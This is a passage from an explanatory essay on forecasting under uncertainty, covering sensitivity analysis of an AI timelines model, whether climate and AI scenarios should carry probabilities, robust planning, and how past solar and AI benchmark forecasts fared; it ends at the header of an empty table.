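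Because the code was open, readers could also see where the explanation and the calculation differed. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to predict when AI would reach the level of the best humans. But titotal found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. The AI Futures Project replied that the curve had informed those dates, and clarified the text. It also apologised for a widely shared chart that looked like the model's output but came from a separate, simplified curve. The chart was supposed to use a reduction per doubling of 15% instead of 10%, and a further coding error changed its shape.

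Other readers could test their own doubts. *The practical value of flawed models*, for example, set the chance of accelerating growth to almost zero. Lifland also began logging the effect of each revision. In May 2025, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research delayed the simpler method's median by 13 months, while adding uncertainty about α delayed it by only one. α may still matter, because values above and below 10% move the date in opposite directions, which can widen the range while leaving the median almost unchanged.

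titotal objected that the model had too many parameters for 11 data points. The AI Futures Project answered that forecasters who leave out a factor still have to guess at its effect, because they then adjust the result by intuition. That is a good argument for writing the guesses down, but publishing them doesn't turn them into evidence or make the result more precise. The group's later *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that only some of its parameter values come from data, and lets readers change the others on a website. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds the condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which readers of earlier dates might have missed.

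### Testing how much each parameter matters

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result depends on each input. The accelerating curve makes a convenient example because one line gives the time needed for n doublings:

t = (T₀/α) × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ].

If α is zero, the time is T₀ × n. This leaves out the rest of Lifland and Jurkovic's model, including AI's effect on research.

In a one-at-a-time analysis, the analyst changes one parameter and keeps the others at their central values. With all parameters at their central values, the AI reaches the required time horizon in 37 months. The table uses Lifland's published intervals for the first doubling time and the required time horizon, and illustrative ranges for the other two parameters.

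| Parameter | Range | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling time | 2.5 to 9 months | 21 to 74 |
| Reduction per doubling (α) | 0 to 20% | 73 to 22 |
| Required time horizon | 1 month to 1,200 years | 28 to 41 |
| Starting time horizon | 7.5 to 30 minutes | 38 to 36 |

The required time horizon seems to matter little across its enormous range only because α stays at 10%, which makes the later doublings very short. If α is zero, the same range gives 42 to 104 months. A one-at-a-time analysis misses such interactions because it never changes two parameters together.

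A global analysis varies all parameters at once and divides the variance of the results among them. Suppose α is equally likely to be 0 or 10%, the required time horizon is equally likely to be one month or 1,200 years, and the two are independent. The first doubling time stays at 4.5 months.

| | One month required | 1,200 years required | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 42 months | 104 months | 73 months |
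| α = 10% | 28 months | 41 months | 35 months |
| Average | 35 months | 73 months | 54 months |

The four results have a variance of about 878. The variance between the two row averages is about 373, so α alone accounts for 43% of the total. The required time horizon alone accounts for 40%, calculated the same way from the column averages. The remaining 17% comes from the interaction, because the required time horizon matters much more when α is zero. Analysts call the 43% and 40% first-order indices. Adding the interaction to each gives the total indices, 60% and 57%, which sum to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

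So the required time horizon is almost as important as α here, which was not apparent from the first table. With more parameters, analysts estimate the same indices from thousands of random combinations of parameter values. The results still depend on the ranges they choose, and a narrow range can make any parameter look unimportant.

How much a parameter matters also depends on how it moves with the others. In the first table, halving or doubling the starting time horizon changes the result by only about a month. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, halving it adds a doubling that takes five months, and doubling it removes the first doubling, which takes 4.5 months. The result then ranges from 42 to 32 months instead of 38 to 36. An analyst who treated the two parameters as independent would conclude that the starting value hardly needed measuring.

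### A reporting table for a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues projected how much later AI would reach a one-month time horizon if OpenAI's compute grew more slowly. The table lists what a reader would need to reproduce their projection and how much of it they supply.

| Entry | What Whitfill and colleagues report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and unit | OpenAI's compute for training and experiments, in FLOP | given |
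| Starting value | a point on a chart | no figure in the text |
| Path to 2030 | OpenAI's own spending forecast, as the news site *The Information* reported it | source given, yearly figures left out |
| Path after 2030 | growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate | rule given, rate left out |
| Comparison path | growth continues at the 2018–2025 rate | rule given, rate left out |
| Conversion from dollars to FLOP | FLOP per dollar keeps improving at the 2018–2025 rate | method given, rate left out |
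| Fixed or random | one fixed path for each scenario | given, without probabilities |
| Dependence | training and experimental compute keep the same shares of the total | given, with the error if the shares change |
| Held constant | the response of the time horizon to compute; no software-only singularity | given |
| Response model | growth of the time horizon is proportional to growth of compute | given, with derivation |
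| Version | METR's 2025 time-horizon data; an online tool | data source given, link to code left out |
| Results | one month at 50% reliability in 2029 or 2033; a seven-year delay at 80% | given |
| Prediction interval | none for the dates | left out |
| Sensitivity | separate tests of adding researchers and of a weakening response to compute | given one at a time, no global analysis |

The assumptions and equations are therefore well documented, and most of the gaps are in the numbers. A reader could roughly recover the compute paths by measuring the charts, but would need to account for their different starting levels. The comparison path begins on the fitted trend line, while the slowdown path begins at OpenAI's last data point. Whitfill and colleagues explain that this difference doesn't affect the time horizon, which depends only on how fast compute grows.

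The missing growth rate after 2030 matters more because it affects the last few years of the wait until 2033. Readers can enter their own path in the online tool, but they can't confirm whether it matches the original.

The missing interval could be wide. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. The projected dates rely on the past ratio between growth in the time horizon and growth in compute rather than directly on this estimate. But that ratio comes from a short record at one company, and without an interval for it, a reader can't tell whether the four-year gap between 2029 and 2033 is large or small compared with the error in either date.

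OpenAI has also changed its spending plans since Whitfill and colleagues wrote. A table of the yearly figures would let anyone replace the old plan with the new one and see how far the dates move.

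## Should scenarios be given probabilities?

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century and declined to say which were more likely. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) recount in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* that researchers had built the scenarios with six computer models and a wide range of assumptions. The IPCC argued that nobody could assign likelihoods to them and that the full range was the best description of the uncertainty. Climate scientists soon disagreed about whether leaving out likelihoods was honest or just unhelpful.

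### The argument of 2001

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that if scenarios came without probabilities, people would assign their own. An engineer can't build a separate sea wall for each of 40 emissions scenarios, and the height she picks implies a view about which scenarios are worth guarding against. In the IPCC's later summary of his side of the argument (2007), decision-makers will assign probabilities themselves if experts don't, but without the established techniques for controlling biases in judgement.

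Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), the latter of whom had led the work on the IPCC's scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, but nobody can rerun the 21st century to count how often it ends with high emissions. Van Vuuren and Riahi draw the same contrast in their slides *Probabilistic scenario analysis*. They say researchers can derive probabilities for the climate from its past behaviour because it follows physical laws, whereas future emissions depend on what people decide.

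As Schneider had expected, users supplied their own probabilities. That July, two climate modellers published a probability range for warming by 2100. The IPCC's report gave no probabilities for its emissions scenarios, so they treated 35 of them as equally likely. Their result therefore depended on how many scenarios of each kind the IPCC had included, although the IPCC had not meant those numbers to indicate likelihood. Of the full 40 scenarios, 17 followed a single storyline of rapid economic growth. Weighting all 40 equally gives that storyline a 43% chance, compared with 25% if the four storylines are weighted equally.

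Solar prices also depend on human choices, yet Farmer and Lafond could still test their method on past data, so his opponents' argument about human choice is weaker than it first appears. Emissions in 2100 are hard to forecast mostly because the lead time is so long and there are no similar centuries on which to test a method.

The argument against giving scenarios probabilities is more convincing when the person asking for them helps determine the outcome. A negotiator at a climate summit who asks how likely high emissions are is partly asking what she and her colleagues will do. A coastal town has almost no influence on world emissions, so its engineers can reasonably treat other people's choices as uncertain events, like storms. In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) likewise conclude that the need for probabilities depends on the purpose, the timescale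 and the analyst. They add that people react to forecasts, which makes their behaviour largely unpredictable. If scientists announced a high probability of disaster, governments might act on it and make the disaster less likely.

Dessai and Hulme suggest combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. The IPCC did this in 2021, when it gave a very likely range of warming for each emissions path but no probabilities for the paths themselves. This suits a climate negotiator, who can compare the ranges and choose a path, but a town's engineers still have to decide how much weight to give each path.

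Business planners have also argued for decades about whether to give scenarios probabilities. Millett (2014) reviews the debate in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* and considers it far from settled.

### What a probability can attach to

Suppose a scenario has training compute growing exactly fourfold every year until 2035. The probability of that exact path is practically zero, as is the probability of any other exact path, so comparing their probabilities is not useful. The engineer Granger Morgan makes this point in his slides *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*. A forecaster could sensibly assign a probability to a range of outcomes instead, such as average annual growth between threefold and fivefold.

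The regions also have to cover every possibility without overlapping, and most published scenarios don't. The five AI scenarios from Britain's Government Office for Science are stories, and the world of 2030 might resemble two of them or none. Experts asked to divide 100% among the five would have to assume that one must come true. Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s partly because they thought the long-run future contained possibilities that nobody could list.

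Adding "none of these" to a list of scenarios makes the list cover every outcome, but people still find it hard to give enough weight to a possibility that nobody has described.

### What a good story does to the odds

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how detail affects probability estimates. In April 1982 they asked 245 students in Canada about events that might happen the next year. That July they asked similar questions of 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some respondents estimated the probability of an outcome alone, while others estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause.

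| Outcome | Added cause | Respondents | Average estimate, outcome alone | Average estimate, with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | an earthquake in California | students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | a Russian invasion of Poland | forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | a dramatic rise in oil prices | forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

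The estimates in the last column should be lower, because an earthquake is only one possible cause of a deadly flood. Adding the invasion more than tripled the forecasters' estimate.

Another experiment suggests that the causal link is largely responsible for this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the question was about a heart attack in one man and the age of another, unrelated man. Scenario writers are taught to supply this kind of link because a story depends on events causing one another.

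The table doesn't show which column is wrong. No respondent saw both versions of a question, and the students who judged the flood alone may not have thought of earthquakes. If so, the 2.2% was too low, and the story helped by reminding people of a danger they might otherwise have overlooked. Scenario planners hope for this effect, but the two sets of estimates would still be inconsistent.

In 2008 Morgan and David Keith argued that adding detail to a storyline usually makes it seem more probable and makes other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. They concluded that scenarios without probabilities, which analysts often recommend as a cure for overconfidence, are more likely to make people underestimate the range of possible futures.

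Philip Tetlock found what looks like the opposite problem when he had political experts work through scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and about Japan's economy. *Mind Wide Open*, a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan, reports that the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% beforehand, but that the average expert's total was 158% after the Canadian exercise. Each outcome had become vivid enough to seem likely, and the experts had overlooked that only one could happen.

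Dividing every answer by 1.58 would restore the total to 100% but would not remove the bias, because LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* reports that the inflation was greater for scenarios of change than for the status quo. Suppose an expert began with a 75% chance that Canada would hold together and 25% that it would break up. After the exercise, she gives 70% to holding together and a total of 88% to the various kinds of break-up. Rescaling produces 44% and 56%, so she now expects a break-up only because she imagined it in detail.

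LeCompte also reports that the effect was stronger among specialists than among people outside their field, and strongest among open-minded experts, who otherwise made the best forecasts. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, the more dogmatic experts tended to return to their original estimates, while the open-minded ones moved towards the odds they had given during the exercise. There was limited evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate.

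Tetlock's result and the argument by Morgan and Keith are compatible. People give too much weight to whatever a scenario describes. If the scenarios cover every outcome, the probabilities people assign add up to more than 100%, and if they cover only a few, the other outcomes get too little attention.

Leaving out the numbers wouldn't prevent this error. Tetlock could see it only because he had asked for probabilities and could add them up. An expert who gave no numbers might have been just as confused without anyone noticing. Replacing "probable" with "plausible" may not help either. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire (2025) warns that the change won't stretch participants' thinking if they interpret the two words similarly.

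It seems safer to collect probabilities before anyone reads the stories, and to ask about the broad outcome before its variants. Tversky and Kahneman found that people often recognise the error once the logic is explained. In a betting problem with a coloured die, most students bet on a long sequence instead of a shorter one contained within it, although the shorter one was more probable. When a new group read the arguments for both choices, 76% picked the correct argument. The organisers of a later forecasting tournament taught participants to imagine more futures, but also warned them that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes must not add up to more than 100%.

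### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is one of four emissions scenarios that climate modellers used for the IPCC's 2013 assessment. In it, human activity traps an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Researchers chose the four scenarios to cover a wide range of warming and gave none of them a probability.

Carbon Brief's 2019 explainer *CMIP6* describes how many researchers came to use RCP8.5 as their only no-policy case and call it "business as usual". RCP8.5 was the only very high path in which governments adopt no climate policy, but RCP6.0 was also consistent with little or no policy. RCP8.5 was close to the worst of the outcomes that energy modellers expected without climate policy.

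The label changes the apparent value of climate policy. The next set of scenarios added a path called SSP3-7.0, in the middle of the no-policy range. In the first results from the newer climate models, average warming by the end of the century was 5.5°C on the updated version of RCP8.5, 4.5°C on SSP3-7.0 and 2.1°C on a path with strong policy. Strong policy therefore avoids 3.4°C of warming compared with the worst case, and 2.4°C compared with the middle case. Both figures are correct, but only the second is a fair answer to someone asking what will probably happen without a policy.

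Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers in *Nature* in January 2020 to stop presenting RCP8.5, the worst-case scenario, as the most likely one. They called it highly unlikely, pointing out that it required coal use to rise about fivefold by 2100, while the world's coal use had roughly levelled off. They did not object to using it to study extreme risks.

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, and that the scenario was the best match up to mid-century under existing and announced policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that fossil fuel emissions had been lower than in RCP8.5, and that the totals agreed largely because estimates of land-use emissions were higher. A scenario can therefore match total emissions for 15 years and still have the wrong trend in coal, which dominates its later decades.

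Other defenders argued that thawing permafrost or weakening carbon sinks could produce very high greenhouse gas concentrations even if people emitted less than the scenario assumes. That is a good reason to study a very hot world, but it doesn't make the scenario's coal use more believable. The newest scenario set makes it easier to separate emissions assumptions from carbon-cycle effects, because most climate models will calculate the carbon cycle themselves.

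Van Vuuren and colleagues lowered that set's highest path because they consider the earlier high emission levels implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions trends. They give no probabilities to the paths they kept, but calling a path implausible is a judgement about its probability, and they had to make that judgement to decide where the range should end.

The case mostly supports Schneider. Without probabilities from the experts, many researchers in effect treated the worst case as the normal one, and the mistake lasted for years. But they didn't need a precise probability to avoid it. A plain statement that RCP8.5 lay near the top of the no-policy range, repeated wherever people downloaded the data, might have been enough.

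### Odds for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters to estimate the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, based on a short description of each scenario. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. In the rapid one, it outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. In results from late 2025, the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, which leaves about half for moderate progress.

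The descriptions are too loose for anyone to measure directly which one has come true, so the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each description fitted best. This gives the question a definite answer, but a share isn't quite a probability. An expert who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose the rapid scenario gives the same number as one who is sure that 23% of a divided panel will choose it, though the two would plan very differently.

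The institute also asks what would happen under each scenario, for example to economic growth. Readers can then see whether two economists disagree about how likely rapid progress is or about how much growth it would bring, which a single overall forecast would hide. A reader who thinks the panel underestimates the chance of rapid progress can keep its growth forecasts for each scenario and weight them by her own probabilities.

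Checking the conditional answers is harder, because the world will follow at most one of the three scenarios. If panellists give wild estimates for the rapid scenario and progress turns out to be moderate, their record won't suffer.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND want policymakers to rely less on probabilities. They compare AI to contingencies such as a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for even if they disagree about how likely it is. They recommend using AI forecasts to structure a set of plausible, consequential and demanding scenarios, and concentrating on those for which governments are least prepared.

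They also want forecasters to ask conditional questions. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether she could change it. Knowing how the chance depends on investment, diplomacy or regulation would help her more. The institute does something close to this, but its scenarios describe the speed of progress, which no minister can simply choose.

Plans should say which developments would trigger a review. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would undermine plans that assume slow progress. Safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while job programmes can wait for actual changes in the labour market.

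This is sensible advice for deciding what to think about, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. Suppose one scenario has a 2% chance and would cost a country $1 trillion, while another has a 40% chance and would cost $50 billion. The expected loss is $20 billion in each case. If the chance of the first is really 0.02%, its expected loss is only $200 million. A treasury dividing its budget between them needs to know which probability is closer to correct, however consequential the first scenario is. Sarma and colleagues' plausibility test requires a minimum probability, but they don't state what it is.

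### How to plan without agreed odds

Lempert and colleagues call the usual approach "predict-then-act". Analysts estimate the probability of each future, calculate how well each policy would do on average, and recommend the best. This works for many problems, but they argue that climate policy often involves "deep uncertainty", where people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities to put into it, or the values by which to rank the results.

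Their alternative starts with the policies. As in scenario discovery, analysts run a model many times to find what a policy's failures have in common, then look for a cheap change that would protect against them. A robust policy does reasonably well compared with other policies across a wide range of futures, even if it is best in few of them.

An example shows how this can work without probabilities. Suppose a government is considering a licensing system for AI. It can wait, build the full system now, or set up a small office that could expand quickly. The table gives invented total costs, in billions of dollars, including the damage from having too little regulation.

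| Plan | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 20 | 14 |
| Small office | 2 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Full system | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's cost and the cost of the best plan for the same scenario. If progress is rapid, waiting costs 20 and the full system costs 6, so the regret from waiting is 14. The small office has the lowest maximum regret, and the government can choose it without deciding how likely any scenario is.

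The analysts can then work out which odds would change the choice. The small office has the lowest average cost whenever the chance of rapid progress is between about 16% and 40%, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between slow and moderate progress. Outside that range, another plan might be better. Two ministers who put the chance of rapid progress at 20% and 35% don't need to settle their disagreement, because the small office is the best plan at either estimate.

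Lempert and colleagues are less interested in a single correct probability distribution than in statements such as "policy A is better if high climate sensitivity is more likely than not". They give an example from Lempert and Schlesinger's work on emissions cuts, where the best near-term strategy depended mainly on the probability of severe climate damage and the probability of large swings in the climate. Policymakers could see how high these probabilities would have to be before they should abandon the proposed strategy.

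Morgan recommends a similar procedure for energy forecasts. Analysts should first ask whether a prediction could change a decision, and they needn't make it if it couldn't. Suppose that electricity from gas will cost between 3 and 9 cents per kilowatt-hour and the alternative costs 10 cents. Gas is cheaper across the whole range, so a company choosing between them on cost doesn't need a narrower one. If a prediction could change the decision and analysts can make it precisely enough, they should make it and plan in the ordinary way. They need to look for robust choices, or decisions they can make in stages, only when they can't make a useful prediction.

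### Odds hidden in the choice of scenarios

Critics object that robust planning still relies on implicit probabilities. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and including it can give it a great deal of influence on the plan.

Suppose somebody adds a fourth scenario to the licensing example, in which progress is so fast that AI causes a major disaster. The costs are 100 if the government waits, 60 with the small office and 30 with the full system. The small office's largest regret rises from 3 to 30, while the full system's stays at 6, so the full system becomes the robust choice. The result would be the same whether the disaster had a 10% chance or a one-in-a-million chance, because the method doesn't use its probability.

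When the scenarios have probabilities, the new one affects the choice only if it is likely enough. If the other three keep the relative probabilities the expert panel gave them, the full system has a lower average cost than the small office only when the chance of disaster exceeds about 4.5%. Somebody also has to decide whether to include the disaster in the table, and it is hard to see how they could decide this without some idea of its probability.

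Lempert and colleagues concede that analysts must choose the models, the ranges of the inputs and the policies to compare, and that their approach is in many respects more subjective than predict-then-act. But they argue that it encourages analysts to look for futures in which a plan would fail, whereas those who must produce a probability distribution may feel pressure to understate the uncertainty. They also think decision-makers tend to believe the expert probabilities that suit their existing values, so official probabilities might not settle many disagreements.

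The objection is correct, but it is weaker when analysts report the probability at which the decision would change. The small office has the lower average cost whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 1%, so the government doesn't have to know which is right. It only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 4.5%. Experts who refuse to give a probability for the disaster might still be willing to make that judgment.

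## How well have forecasts and projections done?

Forecasters and modellers have mostly predicted too little progress in the technologies that improved fastest. Energy modellers badly underestimated how far solar costs would fall, and since 2021 most forecasters have underestimated AI's results on tests of mathematics and coding. But forecasters have also erred in the other direction, expecting too much of green hydrogen and more public worry about AI than there has been.

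### Scoring a forecast

Anyone can compare a forecast directly with the outcome. For the probability of an event, a common measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, but 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

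In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the first results. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores on that question are 0.95 and 0.84, which are both very poor and not very different. A logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates the two groups more clearly because it penalizes near-certain forecasts that prove wrong much more heavily. Under that rule, giving 1% to something that happens is twice as bad as giving it 10%.

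When a forecast is a probability distribution, for example over future prices, one can check where the actual outcome fell in it. About one outcome in 20 should land above a good forecaster's 95th percentile, so a single such miss may be bad luck, but a run of them suggests the forecasts were poor.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions were, so researchers compare forecasters with simple rules. In the institute's tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The questions somewhat favored these rules, because many of the 38 that resolved concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

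### Splitting the error of a projection

A projection can miss because the drivers took another path or because the outcome responded to them differently. To separate the two, a modeller reruns the projection with the drivers' actual values:

actual − projected = (rerun − projected) + (actual − rerun).

The first bracket is the error from the wrong driver path. The second is the error in the response, which includes ordinary shocks.

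In the slow solar scenario, cumulative production grows by 10.5% a year and the median price falls to 68% of its starting level in ten years. If production actually grew by 37% a year and the price fell to 20% of its starting level, rerunning Wright's law with the actual production would give 30%.

| | Price, relative to the start | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Original projection | 68% | −0.38 |
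| Rerun with actual production | 30% | −1.21 |
| Actual price | 20% | −1.61 |

The projection missed by 1.23 in logarithms. The wrong production path accounts for 0.83 of that, or about two-thirds, and the response accounts for the other 0.40. The actual price is also well inside the rerun's 95% interval, which runs from 11% to 80%. The modeller therefore has no strong reason to give up Wright's law, but should reconsider the production path.

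The two errors can also cancel out. If the modeller had assumed fast growth but production had grown slowly, and the price had still fallen to 30%, the projection would have looked perfect. Rerunning the model with actual production would have given 68%, suggesting that something other than production was lowering the price.

Way and colleagues tested their method on historical data before using it. For a series of past dates, they estimated Wright's law from earlier data, then forecast costs using the deployment that actually followed. Most of the later costs of solar power, wind power and batteries fell within the forecasts' 95% intervals. The results for electrolysers were worse because their record is short and erratic, but the intervals were suitably wide.

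### The solar projections

The clearest failure of projections comes from the integrated assessment models that inform the IPCC's work on climate policy. Nine modelling teams in a comparison project called AMPERE produced 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

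The average projection implies that the cost would fall to 77% of its 2010 level over ten years, and even a decline of 6% a year implies a fall to only 54%. The actual cost fell to about 20%. The error is worse because the project reported its results in 2014, four years into the period.

Many of these models use Wright's law, which on its own would have projected much larger falls. But modellers usually add two kinds of limit. A cost floor is a level below which the modelled cost cannot fall, and a deployment limit caps how fast the world can build. Suppose the cost starts at 100 and falls by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, so that it should be 35 after four doublings. With a floor of 60, the modelled cost stops falling during the second doubling. Rerunning the model with the correct production would still give 60, so the error is in the response. With no floor but a deployment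 limit that allows only one doubling, the model gives 77. Rerunning it with all four doublings gives 35, so the whole error comes from the driver.

Modellers set these limits because their models are built to find the cheapest energy system, often with perfect foresight. If future solar costs are low, a model without limits may add solar power faster than any real society could. Some limit is therefore necessary, but nobody knows where it should be. Way and colleagues point out that tighter limits always make clean energy more expensive and scarcer in the results. They know of no empirical evidence for cost floors, and actual solar costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors that modellers set.

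Way and colleagues found that projected costs were consistently too high even in the scenarios with the most aggressive policies and the fastest technical progress. This undercuts the usual defence that these were projections, not forecasts, which would be a good defence if the world had simply adopted stronger climate policies than the scenarios assumed. Way and colleagues conclude that it would have been a bad idea to treat the results even as conditional forecasts, which is what projections are supposed to be.

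Their answer is convincing, although it is not based on a full rerun of the nine models with actual deployment. Cost and deployment affect each other in these models, so a cost floor that is too high also makes a model project too little deployment, and the two errors are hard to separate afterwards. But if real costs have already fallen below the floor, the floor is wrong whatever the deployment path, so at least part of the error must lie in how the modelled costs respond to deployment.

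The 2,905 projections are weaker evidence than they sound, because they came from nine teams with similar methods and are closer to nine opinions. Solar costs also fell unusually fast in the 2010s. Their long-run rate of decline is nearer 10% a year, and extending that rate from 2010 would have put the 2020 cost at 35% of the 2010 level, which was also too high but much closer than 77%. A 2010 forecast using a simple version of Wright's law was far more accurate than any of the model projections. The models have done better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels, because their costs changed less.

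Forecasters have also overestimated progress in clean energy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. By 2010, solar module prices had been falling for decades. Forecasters had little such record for hydrogen or carbon removal, so they relied mostly on hopes and announced plans.

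### Technology forecasts over decades

Few researchers have checked forecasts over longer periods. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel review the list, and the judges decided that fewer than half had arrived in time. If "very likely" means around 80% or more, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. But about 80% of their forecasts about computers and communications came true, a far higher share than in the other fields.

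Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar divide in 2018, when experts assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The forecasts were fairly accurate overall, and more so for technologies that gather and process information than for those that produce physical effects. Computing followed a steady trend throughout both periods, which may explain much of why forecasts about it were more accurate. Forecasts about AI may not be as accurate, since AI depends on more than cheaper computing.

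In a 2019 review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that he could learn little from past forecasts of ten years or more about how well long-range forecasting works. Most were too vague to judge, and hardly any came with probabilities. There was usually also no simple baseline to compare them with, so nobody could tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult or obvious.

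The forecasts that people still quote are also a poor sample of all the forecasts made. If 1,000 people each made ten yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin, about one of them would get all ten right, and people would still be quoting that person's forecasts 30 years later. Researchers can avoid this bias by scoring every forecast on a list written in advance, as Albright did.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. This openness is unusual, but the percentage is hard to interpret because the forecasts came without probabilities. A 48% success rate would be excellent if the predicted events had seemed unlikely, but poor if they had seemed almost certain.

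### Early forecasts of AI benchmarks

Most AI forecasts with probabilities and clear questions are recent. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned some of the first from professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind. They predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of each June from 2022 to 2025. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt 2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results.

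The largest miss was on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score was 6.9% when the contest began, and forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. AI also did somewhat better than expected at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat worse at recognising images altered to cause errors, which tests robustness more than ability.

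The platform limited how wide some distributions could be, which explains part of the overconfidence. The limit can't explain all of it, because Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, an experienced forecasting group, to forecast 2026 MATH scores with no such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Luck also affected the forecast's score. Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. The previous best was about 7%, so a day earlier the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. This doesn't excuse the forecasters, who gave almost no probability to such a jump, but when progress comes in steps, a score can depend heavily on the date the question closes.

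Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was surprising. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

He had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons, which is the same idea as rerunning a projection. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH did happen. But he had forgotten that newer models would train on more data overall, which raised the score. He had also forgotten that the next record-holding model might use much less specialised mathematical text than the last one, which probably lowered the score. His forecast was good partly because these mistakes had opposite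 effects.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave similar results over a longer lead time. Across questions on MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, while experts in the field had assigned 24.6%. Superforecasters are good at questions where the world changes slowly, and expecting slow change seems to have hurt them on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

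*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a set of 111. Progress on benchmarks was faster than the Metaculus crowd expected, but the growth of computing hardware and the number of new papers were below its forecasts. These errors roughly cancelled, so pooling all the questions would show no bias. The crowd's average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site, on a scale where spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range scores zero.

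The hardware result calls for some caution because several of those questions were about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast the coming year, and 421 took part. They were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results.

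| Quantity | Latest value when asked | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
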